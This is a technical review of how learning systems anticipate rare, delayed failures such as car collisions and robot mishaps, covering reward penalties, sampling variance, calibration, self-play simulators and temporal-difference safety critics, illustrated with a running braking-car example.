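# Learning to Anticipate Failures from Rare and Late Negative Feedback

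## The problem of rare and late failure signals

Learning to anticipate failures means training a machine on records of past accidents to recognise the next one while there is still time to prevent it. The accident may be a car hitting an obstacle, a walking robot falling over, or a patient developing a condition that no treatment can reverse. An older engineering approach is to use physics to work out which situations are dangerous and prohibit the machine from entering them. Learning is attractive when the physics is uncertain or too complicated to work out. However, learning is harder because accidents are rare and are recorded only some time after the decisions that caused them.

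### States, actions and the failure signal

Most research on the problem borrows its language from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines the terms. At each time step, the learner observes a state, which describes the situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a car nearing a wall, distance and speed together are enough, but both are needed because a car 30 metres away may be crawling or racing. A sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. If a task divides naturally into separate attempts, each one is called an episode.

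A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which a controller chooses an action in each state. The learner looks for a policy that earns the largest return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. A value function gives the return the learner can expect from a state, or from a state and an action, if it follows a given policy afterwards. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning methods use this recursion to pass information about a late event backwards, from each state to the one before it.

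A failure signal is a yes-or-no record of whether a failure has happened. In the scheme above, it can serve as a reward that is almost always zero. The textbook's example is a cart that must keep a pole upright. The reward is −1 when the pole falls past a given angle or the cart runs off its track, and 0 at every other step. The return K steps before a failure is roughly −γᴷ⁻¹, and the learner gets no other feedback on how well it is balancing the pole.

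### The braking car

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. It cannot steer away, its brakes slow it by at most 6 m/s², and its controller makes a decision ten times a second. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. If the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it is less than 33.3 metres from the obstacle, it will hit it.

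A car that coasts from the 33.3-metre mark hits the obstacle 1.7 seconds later. A car that brakes as hard as it can from just inside the mark still hits it, at low speed, after as much as 3.3 seconds. The collision is therefore recorded some 17 to 33 decisions after it became certain, and none of those decisions could have prevented it.

The faster a car is moving, the farther from an obstacle a collision becomes unavoidable. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, does the same calculation for a unit mass under a unit braking force and finds that the set of states from which a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed. Our car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 133 metres from 40 m/s.

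States fall into three kinds. In a failed state, the car is touching the obstacle. In an unavoidable-failure state, the car has not yet hit the obstacle but will, whatever the controller does. A car 30 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s is in this state. At 40 metres and the same speed, the car is in a risky but recoverable state. It can coast for three more steps and still stop with 0.7 metres to spare, but after a fourth step of coasting it can no longer avoid a collision. Stopping that close to the obstacle is a near miss, an event that came close to failure, but the failure signal records it only as "no".

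Researchers have several names for states from which failure is unavoidable. *Inevitable collision states* introduced that term to robotics and defined it for both fixed and moving obstacles. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients and calls these states dead-ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls them irrecoverable and gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but will, even if it brakes immediately.

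Researchers define "safe" in different ways. For Thomas and colleagues, a safe state is one from which the controller can still avoid failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) follows an older convention from viability theory, in which every state short of failure counts as safe. Its example is a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. Under this convention, the car is safe until it crashes, but it is already "unviable" because it can't avoid the crash.

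The edge at 33.3 metres is sharp partly because the brakes in the example always deliver the same force. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy can guarantee safety forever. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure for a specified number of steps with a specified high probability.

### Rarity and lag

Rarity (p) is the probability of a failure per step, trip or trajectory. Lag (L) is the number of steps between the decision that made a failure possible or certain and the failure signal. Both make learning harder. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review of how learners assign credit or blame for an outcome to actions, criticizes the literature for often conflating the two. Actions with delayed effects may still cause outcomes all the time, whereas when effects are sparse, the outcome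 rarely varies with the action, so the learner seldom has anything to learn from.

A failure signal can be late or rare without being both. A driver who never brakes for the obstacle crashes on every trip, so the failure probability p is 1, but the lag is still 17 steps. A robot hand that drops a glass as soon as it opens has a lag of one step, but may do this only once in 100,000 grasps.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) studied a simulated humanoid controller whose failure probability p was about 1 in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000. Another 300,000 episodes with the finished controller would be expected to produce only about three failures to study. When failures are this rare, each trial provides very little information on average, and even less as controllers improve.

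Lag causes different problems. One is that discounting shrinks the penalty at earlier steps. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 1 at the moment of contact is worth 0.85 when it is 17 steps away and 0.73 when it is 33 steps away, which is tolerable. With γ at 0.9, it is worth only 0.19 and 0.03. A designer may want some of this shrinkage. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) deliberately uses a discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels.

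A learner can also blame the wrong actions for a failure. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most methods of assigning credit rely on recency, giving most of the credit for an outcome to the actions closest to it. In the car example, a driver who notices the obstacle at 30 metres brakes hard until the crash, so the last 20-odd actions are all "brake". A learner that relies on recency will conclude that braking causes collisions. The actual cause was the decision to coast a little earlier, but nothing in the failure signal identifies that decision.

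The late braking cut the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 6 m/s, but a yes-or-no signal gives a collision at either speed the same label.

For the car, the lag is limited because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a driver never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. They assume more generally that failure follows any irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines such a number for each state, calling a state k-irrecoverable if failure must come within k steps regardless of control. At 20 m/s, the smallest such k is about 33 just inside the mark and 13 at a distance of 20 metres. Not every system has such a convenient limit. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. A crash may be unavoidable from the moment it enters, however long it goes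 on flying.

### Warning, ranking and acting

Learning from failures can yield a predictor, a critic or a controller, and the three have different jobs.

A predictor warns of failures by estimating, from the current state, how likely one is within some number of steps if the system keeps behaving as it has. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained one as a separate neural network alongside the controller. They called the number of steps its "fear radius" and found that a small radius seemed not to help, because the network then raised the alarm only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable. In the car example, a predictor that looks ten steps ahead covers 20 metres of coasting, so its first alarm, though correct, sounds 13 metres after the last chance to stop. A useful predictor needs enough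 lead time, which is the time between a correct warning and the failure it predicts. For the coasting car, the lead time has to exceed 1.7 seconds if the brakes are to prevent the collision.

A safety critic estimates the probability of later failure from a state and an action together, so it can rank the actions open to the controller. With 35 metres left, the car stops with 1.7 metres to spare if it brakes now. If it coasts for one more step, 33 metres remain, and it collides at 2 m/s even under full braking. A good critic scores braking near 0 and coasting near 1, whereas a predictor would give the situation a single score. Ranking is also useful when no machine acts on the result. For example, the method in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* scores each possible treatment by the lowest probability of a bad outcome still achievable after it, to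 identify treatments to avoid.

A controller may learn caution directly, through penalties for failure, or it may rely on a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The filter of Eisele and colleagues substitutes the closest action that it classifies as keeping failure avoidable. Mistakes are more serious in a controller than in a predictor because the controller acts on them. A false alarm from a predictor wastes someone's attention, but the same false alarm can make a controller brake hard in traffic.

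A controller that learns by trial and error also needs examples of failure. Its exposure is the number of unsafe actions it takes while learning, and outside a simulator each of those actions can cause damage.

### Failure labels and safety envelopes

Failures are usually easy to recognise after they happen. A bumper sensor, for example, registers contact. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that designers can readily identify a fallen robot or a dropped object, but struggle to specify beforehand the conditions that lead to these failures. Their learner therefore receives only an indicator of whether a given state is unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) also assumes only a sparse indicator of catastrophic failure. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to list violations, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, but not irrecoverable states, because identifying those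 would require knowing how the system moves.

Labelling a state as a failure still requires some human judgement. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), a car on the kerb counts as a failed state because people have decided that it should.

A safety envelope is a set of limits on states or actions that people choose before learning starts, based on physics, rules or expert judgement. For the car, the limit is that the distance to the obstacle must stay above v²/12. Unlike a controller that learns from failure labels, one that obeys this rule never has to crash to learn where the danger begins.

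However, the rule works only if the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, and a driver who trusted the old rule and braked at its limit would hit the obstacle at 14 m/s. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) state in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. A failure label comes too late to prevent the failure it records, but it reflects what happened on the actual road rather than what the rule assumed.

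Envelopes are also hard to compute for systems more complex than a car on a straight line. LaValle wrote that sampling-based motion planners, which search for a path by trying out many candidate movements, do not compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated, and that no practical method could accurately determine whether a given state lies in it. He was discussing planning with known equations of motion, and not knowing the physics adds a further difficulty.

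For a system without randomness, however, *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* observes that the set of failed states and the system's dynamics together determine exactly which states are irrecoverable and which allow the controller to stay safe indefinitely. Failure labels give a learner examples of failed states, but it has to learn the dynamics from experience, and experience near the boundary of the recoverable states is scarce and dangerous to collect.

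How much of a safety envelope can a machine learn from failure labels alone, and how many failures must it cause or observe to do so? In the car example, the machine would have to recover the curve v²/12 from a handful of collisions, each recorded 17 to 33 steps after the car crossed the curve.

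## Why rare failures teach so little

A learner that maximises its average return will avoid accidents only if the penalty for one is large enough to affect the average. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that a penalty this large makes the average too noisy to learn from.

### The size of the penalty

One example is a car learning to overtake. Each attempt is one trajectory, whose return G lies between −1 and 1 unless the car has an accident. Accidents happen with probability p and give a return of −r. They therefore lower the average return by about pr, and if pr is tiny, the learner has little reason to avoid them.

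Suppose a bold policy earns 1 for each overtake it completes, and it completes all of them except for one accident in a million attempts. A cautious policy gives up on some overtakes, averages 0.8 and never has an accident. With a penalty of 1,000 per accident, accidents lower the bold policy's average by only 0.001, to 0.999, which is still well above 0.8. The cautious policy has the higher average only when the penalty exceeds about 200,000.

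Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the penalty r must be much larger than 1/p. This is a little stricter than necessary. The penalty has to exceed the gain from recklessness on ordinary trips, divided by p, and because ordinary returns span only 2 units, a penalty of 2/p is always enough. But their order of magnitude is right. For p = 10⁻⁶, the penalty may have to be in the hundreds of thousands or millions, while ordinary rewards are about 1.

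Such a penalty has a drastic effect on the variance of the return, which is the average of G² minus the square of the average of G. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the average return can't be larger in size than pr + (1 − p). Hence

Var(G) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the first term of the variance is 1/p and the second is less than 4. For p = 10⁻⁶, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, even though 999,999 returns in a million lie between −1 and 1.

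The standard error of an average over n trajectories is √(Var(G)/n). To reduce this error to 0.1, the learner needs 10⁶/0.01, or 10⁸, trajectories. Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1, and 100 trajectories would be enough.

Those 10⁸ trajectories contain about 100 accidents, and the number of accidents determines the precision of the estimate. A count of k rare events has a relative error of about 1/√k, which is 10% for k = 100. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies the error and the estimated quantity by the same factor.

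Smaller samples usually make the policy look better than it is, and occasionally make it look much worse. Accidents should lower the average by 1. But 100,000 trajectories have a 90% chance of including no accident, which leaves the average too high by 1. Otherwise they usually include a single accident, which lowers the average by 10.

### From the return to the gradient

To improve a policy, a learner needs the gradient of the average return, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Policy gradient methods estimate it from each trajectory as

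G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t. Each term in the sum points towards making that action more likely, and the return scales them all. An accident with a penalty of a million therefore pushes the network a million times harder than a good trip does, and it pushes against every action in the trajectory.

Lag makes this worse. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, a trajectory lasts about 250 decisions. If one decision causes an accident, the other 249 receive the same very large update. The learner has to average over many accidents to find out which action they had in common.

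A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from G, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the learner would then have to estimate the baseline from the same returns, with the same variance. A constant baseline also makes little difference to a return of −1,000,000. A baseline that varied with the state could remove more of the noise, but it would have to predict the accident, which the learner has not yet learned to do.

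The paper also gives a simpler limit, which is that a learner needs 1/p trajectories on average to see one accident, or a billion at the paper's target accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a lower bound for any algorithm that optimises the expected return, so they place hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system. The bound holds only if the learner samples ordinary trips and has no other source of information about danger.

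### The curse of rarity

Uneventful data also add noise. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider any neural network trained on n samples, of which only a small share ρ are informative. The usual estimate averages Y, the gradient computed from one sample, over all n samples. Their alternative sets Y to zero for every uninformative sample but still divides by n.

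The theorem requires that the gradients of the uninformative samples average to zero. The estimates with and without these samples then have the same expected value, the true gradient μ, so dropping the samples introduces no bias. It also never increases the variance.

A further assumption shows how much the variance falls. If the size of the gradient is independent of whether the sample is informative, the informative samples contribute exactly a share ρ of the average of Y². For each component of the gradient, the variance per sample after filtering is then

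ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²)

which is at most ρ times the original variance. If one sample in a million is informative, discarding the rest cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, partly because of how they define rarity. They measure it as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ, so an event with probability 10⁻⁶ has rarity 6. In terms of the probability ρ itself, the variance grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

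Their theorem and the 2016 argument concern different sources of noise. If the accident penalty is a million, accidents supply nearly all the variance. The independence assumption then fails, and discarding ordinary trips barely helps. The theorem is most useful when the penalty is modest. Suppose the penalty is 1 and ordinary gradients are also about 1 in size. Accidents with p = 10⁻⁶ then contribute only about 10⁻⁶ to the average gradient, and noise from the ordinary samples hides that contribution until n reaches about 10¹². Without the ordinary samples, n need only reach about 10⁶. That is far fewer trips, but still about 1/p, because the learner has to drive about that many to encounter one accident.

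Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. Ordinary driving teaches a car something, such as how to stay in its lane. Liu and Feng say their point still holds if the gradients from ordinary data are close to zero. They also say independence is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

### Why crashes alone are not enough

Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of the same title, warn that keeping only the crashes may not work, because the informative data must also include near misses.

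In the braking car example, a dataset of only crashes contains no car that braked in time, so braking is correlated with collisions in the data. Only the near misses show that braking slightly earlier prevents the crash. In the theorem's terms, the gradients from near misses don't average to zero, so discarding them biases the estimate.

A learner can discard much of a crash trajectory. Liu and Feng note that the part before the danger arises may contain no information. By the same reasoning, the part after the crash becomes unavoidable contains none either. The useful decisions lie in a short stretch between the two, and to find it a learner needs some idea of which states are dangerous. Liu and Feng acknowledge that defining the informative set is difficult and depends on the task.

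### Base rates and false alarms

The same imbalance also affects a predictor. Suppose it examines driving in one-second windows, and one window in 100,000 is dangerous. It detects 99% of the dangerous windows and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones.

Of ten million windows, 100 are dangerous, and the predictor catches 99 of them. It also raises 99,999 false alarms among the 9,999,900 safe windows. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99/100,098, or about 0.1%. A driver would hear a false alarm about every 100 seconds and a correct one about every 28 hours.

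Better detection would barely help, since catching all 100 dangerous windows would still leave precision at 0.1%. Precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, which is how often dangerous windows occur.

One remedy is to wait for alarms in two consecutive windows. If errors in the two were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.01% and precision would rise to about 9%. But errors tend to persist, because the shadow or parked lorry that caused the first false alarm is often still there a second later. Waiting also uses a second of lead time, and the coasting car needs more than 1.7 seconds.

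The problem does not show up in accuracy, the share of all windows classified correctly. The predictor above is 99% accurate, while a predictor that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

### Changing the loss function

The loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, has the same problem. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is −log q for each prediction, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gives every window a danger probability of 1 in 100,000 has an average loss of only 0.000125. Perfect prediction would lower this to zero, so learning to recognise danger can reduce the loss by very little.

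**Reweighting** multiplies the loss on each dangerous window by a constant. A weight of 99,999 gives the dangerous windows as much total influence as the safe ones. But with batches of 256 windows, only about one batch in 390 contains a dangerous window, and that batch produces a very large gradient. The large weight causes the same kind of variance as the large accident penalty.

**Balanced sampling** fills half of every batch with dangerous windows, so they push the network's weights in small, regular steps, but it adds no new information. With 100 dangerous windows and ten million safe ones, each dangerous window appears about 100,000 times in a single pass through the safe windows, and the network may simply memorise it. According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing and related methods usually cope with imbalances below about 1,000 to 1, but imbalances in safety-critical driving perception often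 exceed a million to 1.

**Focal loss** reduces the loss on examples that the network already gets right, by multiplying −log q by (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, if a network gives every window a danger probability of 1%, 100,000 safe windows contribute a total cross-entropy loss of about 1,005, against 4.6 for one dangerous window. Under focal loss with k = 2, the safe windows contribute about 0.1 and the dangerous one 4.5, so the network can now improve most by learning to recognise the danger. However, focal loss distorts the predicted probabilities. With k = 2, the output that minimises the expected loss for a true risk of 1% is about 15%.

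**Conditional value-at-risk**, a measure borrowed from finance, is the average loss over the worst α% of cases:

CVaR_α(ℓ) = E[ℓ | ℓ > ν_α]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and ν_α is the threshold that the worst α% exceed. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, turned this into a training method at General Motors. They computed the loss for every example in a batch, found the threshold, and updated the network using only the examples above it.

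In one study, a network learned to imitate a rule-based driver in a racing simulator from recordings of mostly straight driving, with a few bends and overtakes. After one further round of training on the 10% of examples with the highest losses, its collisions with parked cars fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero. Its performance on easy examples got slightly worse.

The test covered about 480 miles, on which the earlier version would have had about four collisions, so a run without any is decent evidence of improvement. But a system with a true rate of 0.6 collisions per 100 miles could also complete the test without one by luck. Earlier design changes, such as predicting a path instead of steering commands, had already brought collisions down from 183 per 100 miles. Bends and overtakes are also far more common than accidents. If one window in 100,000 is dangerous, the worst 10% of a batch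 will nearly always be awkward but harmless.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, can give the difference between safety and a crash no more weight than a small difference in comfort. It samples several trajectories in the same situation and divides each one's deviation from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025) examines a driving reward that drops to zero after any safety violation. If two safe trajectories earn 0.9 and 0.8, their scaled deviations are +1 and −1. If one trajectory earns 0.85 and the other crashes and earns 0, their scaled deviations are also +1 and −1. *Plan-R1* concludes that GRPO systematically gives too little weight to safety-critical trajectories.

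### Correcting the probabilities

Balanced sampling teaches a network that half of all windows are dangerous, so its probabilities come out far too high. The distortion follows a simple rule. When the true share of dangerous windows is 1 in 100,000 and the training share is one half, the odds of danger (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety) are 99,999 times too large. A network that outputs q′ should therefore report

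q = q′ / (q′ + 99,999(1 − q′))

| Output after balanced training | Actual probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.999 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.99999 | 1 in 2 |

The same correction applies after reweighting by 99,999. Without it, a safety filter that blocks every action scoring above 0.1 would block even actions with a failure probability just over 1 in 900,000. That is one-ninth of the average window's failure probability, so the controller could hardly move.

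Balanced test data are misleading in the same way. The predictor with 99% detection and 1% false alarms has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half dangerous and half safe, but 0.1% on the road.

The correction calibrates the probabilities but doesn't change how the network ranks the windows, so it can't turn a poor detector into a good one. It is also sensitive to small changes in outputs near 1, where 0.999 means a 1% risk and 0.9999 means a 9% risk. It assumes the engineers chose the safe training windows at random. If they deliberately included more near misses, no single factor will correct every window. The factor also becomes outdated if the failure rate changes, for example because the controller starts to act on the warnings.

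### When failures are cheap

This arithmetic is the same whatever a trajectory costs, but if a simulator can run a trip for a tiny fraction of a cent, a learner can afford to wait for 1/p trips. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) with Gigaflow, a simulator in which copies of one policy drive among each other. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total.

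In simulation, the trained policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Even at that rate, simulating enough driving to produce one more incident costs about $15 in computing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the simulated policy drove among copies of itself, with every driver set to put safety first.

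The failure probability p also changes during training. The 2016 argument fixes it at the low value the designer wants to reach, but an untrained policy crashes constantly. Gigaflow's drivers were still leaving their lanes and crashing after 100 million simulated steps, and a full run lasts over a trillion. The simulator also gives some drivers reckless preferences, so the careful ones remain in danger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of training produces many safety-critical interactions that are extremely rare in recordings of human driving.

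Gigaflow also discards uninformative data, broadly in line with Liu and Feng's theorem. For each sample, it estimates how much better or worse the action turned out than the value function predicted, then drops up to 80% of samples, starting with those where the difference is smallest. This method doesn't require defining danger in advance. Even when it discards 80%, it keeps one sample in five, far more than one in a million, and the gain that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report is faster training.

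The penalty can also be much smaller than 1/p. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and published their rewards. A policy earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and loses at most 3 for a collision at 20 m/s. The policy that was better at avoiding collisions still had only 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across three benchmarks, a result they describe as broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

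Small penalties can work because a policy chooses its action separately in each state. Even if only one trip in a million ends in an accident, one more step of coasting makes a collision certain for the braking car at 35 metres. In the Tartu simulator, the reward for a step of forward motion is at most 0.00025 and the penalty for a collision at 2 m/s is up to 1.2, so braking is clearly the better choice. The 1/p argument still holds where the risk is small in every state. If overtaking before a blind bend gains 0.1 and causes a crash once in a million times, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to deter it, so a penalty of 3 is far too small.

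Simulation can also provide only the failures that the simulator can represent and label correctly. In the Tartu experiment, the simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane in about 16% of them. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 for overall driving, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow, although their policies also trained on far less experience.

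Gigaflow gives drivers the positions of other vehicles directly, so they can't learn from it how to handle objects that a camera misidentifies. Training from images takes much more computation. Rowe and colleagues call trial-and-error learning directly from pixels prohibitively inefficient for large driving networks. They instead train one network with direct access to positions, then train a camera-based network to imitate it.

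As the driving improved, the remaining failures also became less useful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare software bugs came to dominate the recorded collisions and off-road events. Many of the off-road events happened at gaps in the simulated road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by numerical errors in the map files. The team had to watch videos of the incidents to separate the bugs from the policy's own mistakes.

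## Predicting failure under the current behaviour

To give a warning, a predictor must score the states before a collision, but the failure signal for all of those states is "no". Learners handle this in two main ways. Horizon labelling marks every state within a fixed number of steps before a failure as dangerous. Temporal-difference learning scores each state using the estimate for the next state, so the signal travels back one step at a time.

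### Labelling the steps before a failure

Let t* be the step at which the next failure happens, or infinity if there is none. Horizon labelling gives the state at step t the label

yₜ = 1 if t* − t ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability of a failure within k steps. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the designer mainly has to choose k. The fear radius of Lipton and colleagues is one such k.

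No single k works for the braking car because its lag is 17 steps if it coasts into the obstacle and 33 if it brakes hard from just inside the 33.3-metre mark. Setting k = 17 labels the first 16 steps of the late-braking crash as safe, although the collision is already certain. Setting k = 33 labels the coasting crash as dangerous from 66 metres, about twice the distance the car needs to stop.

Adding a second label for the time remaining is one way to soften this. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, did so for robot arms. Their predictor covers two kinds of hazard, those involving the robot's body (such as collisions) and those involving objects (such as drops). For each kind, it estimates the probability of a hazard within k steps and the time left as a fraction of k:

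Δₜ = min(t* − t, k) / k

With k = 20, a hazard 5 steps away has the labels 1 and 0.25, and one 19 steps away has 1 and 0.95. Because hazards are rare, Lou and colleagues took extra training samples from the moments just before them.

When the predicted risk rises, a separate controller moves the arm back to an earlier safe position. With one robot policy, this cut the share of simulated runs with a body hazard from 20.8% to 5.2%. When the predictor received one moment of sensor data instead of three, the share fell only to 16.1%. A single image shows how far the arm is from a cup but not how fast it is approaching.

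In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) use a network that produces 20 scores, one for a crash at each 0.1-second step up to 2 seconds ahead. Only the score for the actual time of the crash is labelled 1. They object to the common practice of labelling every frame of an accident video as positive, including those from before anything had gone wrong. In their dashcam tests, though, the new labels improved early warnings only when combined with a network that processes short clips instead of single frames.

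Sometimes the only label is the outcome of a whole run. *ReAP* (2026) gives every step of a successful run the label 0. In a failed run of T steps, it gives step t the label t/(T − 1), which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so nobody has to decide when the failure began. But the label depends on when the recording started. If the braking car's recording starts 100 metres from the obstacle, a coasting car crosses the 33.3-metre mark with a label of about 0.67. If the recording starts at 200 metres, the label at the same mark is about 0.83.

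### The safety critic's target

Temporal-difference learning needs no k. For a state s and action a, the safety critic's score Q should satisfy

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failed state, and γ E[Q(s′, a′)] otherwise

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Srinivasan and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy this equation by minimising

(Q(s, a) − [I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ Q̄(s′, a′)])²

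Here I(s) is the failure signal, which is either 1 or 0. Q̄ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update.

Suppose a coasting car hits the obstacle. The critic learns a score of 1 for the moment of contact, then γ for one step earlier, then γ² for the step before that. When a collision is certain, a state n steps before it gets a score of γⁿ.

| Discount γ | Score 17 steps before a certain collision | Score 33 steps before | Earliest step with a score above 0.1 |
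|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0008% | 6 steps before |
| 0.9 | 17% | 3% | 21 steps before |
| 0.99 | 84% | 72% | 229 steps before |

These scores are slightly lower than the discounted penalties given earlier for the same car, because the critic also discounts the final step into the failed state.

The last column matters if a safety filter blocks actions that score above 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the filter would react to the coasting crash before the car reaches the 33.3-metre mark, but a car that has just crossed the mark under full braking would score only 0.03, too low for the filter to block.

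A discounted score also mixes probability with time. With γ at 0.9, a score of 0.17 could mean a certain collision 17 steps away or a 17% chance of one right now. The score is the probability of failure if every step also had a 10% chance of ending the trip harmlessly. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain probability of failure, as long as every trip eventually ends.

### Reach, bias and noise

A discount γ close to 1 carries both the signal and the critic's errors further back. If the critic's score for some state is too high by 0.1, the score 17 steps earlier will be too high by about 0.017 with γ at 0.9 and 0.084 with γ at 0.99.

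Training a model on its own estimates introduces bias, because those estimates are wrong early in training. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, uses the final outcome of each trip as the target for every state on it. This avoids the bias because the outcome is observed, but outcomes are noisy.

For example, suppose 1,000 recorded trips pass through one state, 35 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Ten came from a side road, and none of them ended in a collision. The other 990 came from a main road, and 99 of them did. The Monte Carlo estimate of the risk on the side road uses only the ten side-road trips and is zero. The temporal-difference estimate, without discounting, is 9.9%, because the side road always leads to a state from which 99 trips in 1,000 crashed. If the state includes everything that affects the future, the road the car came from can't matter, and 9.9% is the better estimate.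 If side-road drivers are more alert and the state omits alertness, 9.9% is too high, and more data won't correct it.

Pooling data in this way can greatly reduce the driving needed when failures are rare. Suppose a crash requires six things to go wrong in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has happened. The crash probability is then one in a million, and estimating it to within 10% by counting crashes takes about 10⁸ trips. A temporal-difference learner in effect estimates the six probabilities separately and multiplies them. If it can start a trial at any of the six stages, it needs about 5,400 trials per stage, or 32,400 in total, for the same precision.

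*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves a more general result for systems with a finite number of states. The data that temporal-difference learning needs can grow only polynomially with the number of states, even when the typical time to a failure grows exponentially. The proof assumes a table with one entry per state, so it does not account for the errors a neural network adds when it generalises between states.

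The theorem also requires that recordings can start in every state short of failure. In the six-stage example, if every trip starts at the beginning, only one in 100,000 reaches the last stage, and the learner again needs 10⁸ trips. Starting trips in later stages reduces the amount of driving but not the number of crashes, since the 5,400 trials of the last stage produce about 540 crashes, whereas the 10⁸ ordinary trips produce about 100. Temporal-difference learning therefore avoids the 1/p limit on trips only if someone supplies near misses to start from, and it still needs examples of failure.

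Two standard techniques lie between the extremes. An **n-step return** uses the real record for n steps and the critic's estimate after that:

target = γᵐ if a failure occurs m ≤ n steps later, and γⁿ Q̄(sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ) otherwise

With n = 1, information about a crash moves back one step each time the learner refreshes the older copy Q̄, so it takes more than 30 refreshes to travel 33 steps, compared with three when n = 10. But with n = 10, each target also depends on the random outcomes of ten real steps and on ten decisions by whichever policy made the recording.

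**Eligibility traces** blend returns of every length. The learner keeps a marker for each state, adds 1 to it at each visit, and multiplies it by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Whenever an estimate is wrong, the learner corrects all the marked states in proportion to their markers. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step temporal-difference learning, and setting it to 1 gives something close to Monte Carlo. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, the marker falls to 0.14 after 17 steps and 0.02 after 33, so the first crash immediately changes the score at the 33.3-metre mark, but only slightly. In a table, λ affects only how quickly the scores settle. After enough crashes, the score 33 steps before a crash is still 0.72, because it depends on γ.

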